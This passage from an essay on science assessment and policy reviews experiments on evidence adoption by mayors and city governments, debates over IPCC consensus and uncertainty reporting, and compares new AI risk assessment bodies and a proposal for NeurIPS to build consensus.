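Researchers can't test what governments would have done without the IPCC, but they have run experiments with local officials. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In one experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered them the results of a study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. To see the results, the officials had to give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States.

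They paid the equivalent of about $36 on average, and slightly more for larger studies. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and good news did not sway them noticeably more than bad. About a quarter didn't change their minds.

A larger experiment tested whether a short session changed what mayors did. At a convention for 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors, researchers invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Such letters had worked in trials elsewhere. In Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and a reminder adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders, and attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10 percentage points.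 Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised it by only about four points.

Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information kept some mayors from acting. They also concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. Most assessment bodies refuse to make recommendations, so it would be useful to know whether the evidence itself made the difference.

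*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether 30 American cities acted on evidence they had produced themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, the cities ran 73 randomised trials with a behavioural-science organisation, testing small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The researchers contacted every department from 2021 onwards and found that the cities had kept the new version in 27% of cases.

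| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| It did better by a statistically significant margin | 30% |
| The city's contact person had left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a message before the trial | 12% |
| The city already sent such a message | 67% |

The cities had helped to design these trials and tried them on their own residents, so the evidence was about as relevant and believable as evidence gets. Yet the results made little difference to what the cities did afterwards. Adoption depended on whether a department already had a routine for sending the message. A department that sent a letter every month only had to change the wording, while one that had started a letter for the trial had to find somebody to keep sending it. The gap in adoption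 was much the same for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and when comparing departments within one city. But nobody had randomly assigned the routines, so some other difference between the departments may explain part of the gap.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful ideas. The employees wanted their leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

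### What carries over to international assessments

The lesson about routines probably applies best to frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews worked like the monthly letter, and no similar international process exists for frontier AI. If the G20 agrees on a compact in Manchester, a fixed date for reviewing it could matter more than its first promises, because governments could then use later assessments to revise it.

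The mayors' session also suggests that explaining findings in person to someone who can act on them helps. Adoption was lower after a contact person left, which weakly supports Haas, who would expect experts to lose influence when their allies lose their jobs.

The size of these effects does not carry over to AI policy. A reminder letter is cheap, no industry lobbies against it, and a Brazilian mayor can decide to send it without asking another country. The mayors also heard about the letters from their own association, whereas the American government regards the UN panel as an overreach. The evidence for the letters came from trials that measured the result directly, but nobody can run a randomised trial of losing control of AI, so ministers have to rely on expert judgement.

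Researchers could test part of this by giving some legislators a single agreed statement about an AI risk and others the full range of expert opinion, then seeing which group more often asked for a briefing or supported a bill. The results would also help settle an argument about whether assessments should aim for agreement.

### Does consensus make assessments too cautious?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate Change Prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of past predictions with later observations and found that IPCC assessments had underestimated several important changes and overestimated others less often. They attributed this to scientific culture, which values restraint and scepticism, so alarming claims need more support than reassuring ones.

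In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by between 9 and 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The newer range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow into the sea much faster, which the models of the time could not represent. The assessment stated this beside the numbers and warned that the rise could be larger. But anyone who compared only the two ranges would have seen the worst case fall, just as specialists were becoming more worried about the ice.

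*Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes et al., 2019) examines this episode along with assessments of acid rain and the ozone layer. It describes how assessors feel pressure to speak with one voice, partly because they fear that visible disagreement will give governments an excuse to do nothing. They then report what everyone in the group can accept, and may leave out a serious possibility because they can't agree on a number. The book recommends that assessors stop treating consensus as the goal and report the range of expert views.

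The record is more mixed for warming itself. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's first assessment projected about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the world has warmed by roughly 0.2 °C per decade. The IPCC also made an embarrassing overstatement in its 2007 assessment, which said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound basis, and the IPCC withdrew it in 2010.

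There is good evidence that assessments understate dangers that models represent poorly, but little evidence that they understate averages that models represent well. The scientists themselves left out fast-flowing ice, so an assessment that doesn't need government approval could have the same gap.

This is worrying for AI, where no model handles the gravest risks well. Bommasani favours consensus but acknowledges that seeking it can play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about these. AI assessments can err in either direction. The forecasts in the 2026 International AI Safety Report greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, while the AI Futures Project's scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

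### Reporting what experts don't agree on

The IPCC now defines its probability terms with numbers. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which can leave a one-in-three chance that the truth lies outside the stated range. In 2021 it improved how it handled the ice sheets by reporting an extreme outcome separately from the likely range. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. It had low confidence in the second figure and did not give it a probability, but an engineer designing a flood barrier can still use it, for example by leaving room to build the barrier higher.

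*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how to quantify catastrophic AI risks. It finds that most research describes scenarios without estimating how probable they are, and doesn't spell out where experts disagree. One remedy comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results.

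Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid requires three steps to succeed in turn. One expert gives the steps probabilities of 50%, 50% and 4%, each assuming the previous steps have succeeded, which makes the overall probability 1%. Another gives 50%, 50% and 40%, which makes it 10%. A group that had to agree on a sentence might write that the risk is "low". The step-by-step estimates show that the experts agree on the first two steps and differ tenfold on the last, so a government knows to pay for a test of the last step.

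The method has limits. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system in the open world, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities. Jackson and colleagues say there is no agreement on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the European code of practice asks developers to use it.

Publishing disagreement is also politically risky because, as Cash and colleagues observe, opponents of an assessment will point to any uncertainty to discredit it. Assessors can limit the damage by also saying plainly what nobody disputes.

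### Should a conference build the consensus?

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to lead the effort to build scientific consensus on AI policy, though he doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything. He would start with narrow technical questions. One is which tests of AI models are sound enough for a law to rely on, and what they cost. Another is how to decide which models a law covers, since researchers still disagree about using computing power as the measure.

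He proposes three inexpensive trials. A standing working group would meet during the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite papers that survey scientists' opinions or reconcile conflicting results. The conference could also hold debates and survey its members before and after.

More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and its online paper-review system could let others take part remotely. Bommasani considers the alternatives worse. The International AI Safety Report already takes over a hundred people many months, and the AI summits change with the politics. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke there of addressing the full range of AI risks, but two years later her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

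The questions are well chosen. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so European officials could use an answer straight away. The weak point is the answer's influence outside the conference. Bommasani thinks that a process good enough to convince AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too. But the American Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report because no government officials had prepared it, so a process that convinces scientists may still fail to convince policymakers.

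He also thinks NeurIPS can manage its ties to industry much as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. That seems optimistic. A reviewer can leave a colleague's paper to somebody else, but a large part of the field has a stake in which companies a law should cover, and the conference depends on those companies for money.

The surveys are the most promising of the three trials because they would record disagreement instead of letting it be negotiated away. They should cover only subjects the attendees know. Thousands of machine-learning researchers can say which tests are reliable, but they have no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a virus.

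### How the AI bodies compare

The table sets out the four features of AI's assessment bodies that bear most directly on salience, credibility and legitimacy.

| | Government approval of findings | Access to company data | Members | Link to a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None, but nominees comment on drafts | No power to demand it; companies review drafts | Over 100 experts, with nominees from 29 countries | AI summits, which take no binding decisions |
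| California working group | None | No power to demand it | Three scholars and twenty colleagues | The governor who had asked for advice |
| EU scientific panel | None | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | 60 experts, none employed by AI providers | The AI Office, which can act at once |
| UN panel | None | No power to demand it | 40 experts from around the world, four of them mainly employed by big technology companies | The General Assembly and the Global Dialogue, which can't regulate AI |

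Governments approve none of these findings, so legitimacy has to come from elsewhere. The UN panel has the best formal claim, a General Assembly vote, but that does not make it legitimate to the United States, which voted against its members. Better science would not change this. American officials consider the subject important, but they have relied on their own dealings with developers, and a panel they consider illegitimate is unlikely to replace those.

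Access to data matters most for credibility, and there only the European panel has an advantage.

The clearest effects so far have come from the two groups with the shortest path to a decision, in California and the European Union. Salience is one explanation, since each group was answering a question its user had just asked. Haas would point to the experts' standing with the people in charge. It may also be that signing a mild bill and writing to two companies were easy decisions to make.

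All three explanations fit, and four bodies this new don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between them. A decision that went against a government's apparent interests would be better evidence. For example, if the European panel issued a qualified alert, its formal warning about a model, and the Commission then restricted that model despite pressure from Washington and from European companies that used it, the decision would be hard to explain by interests alone.
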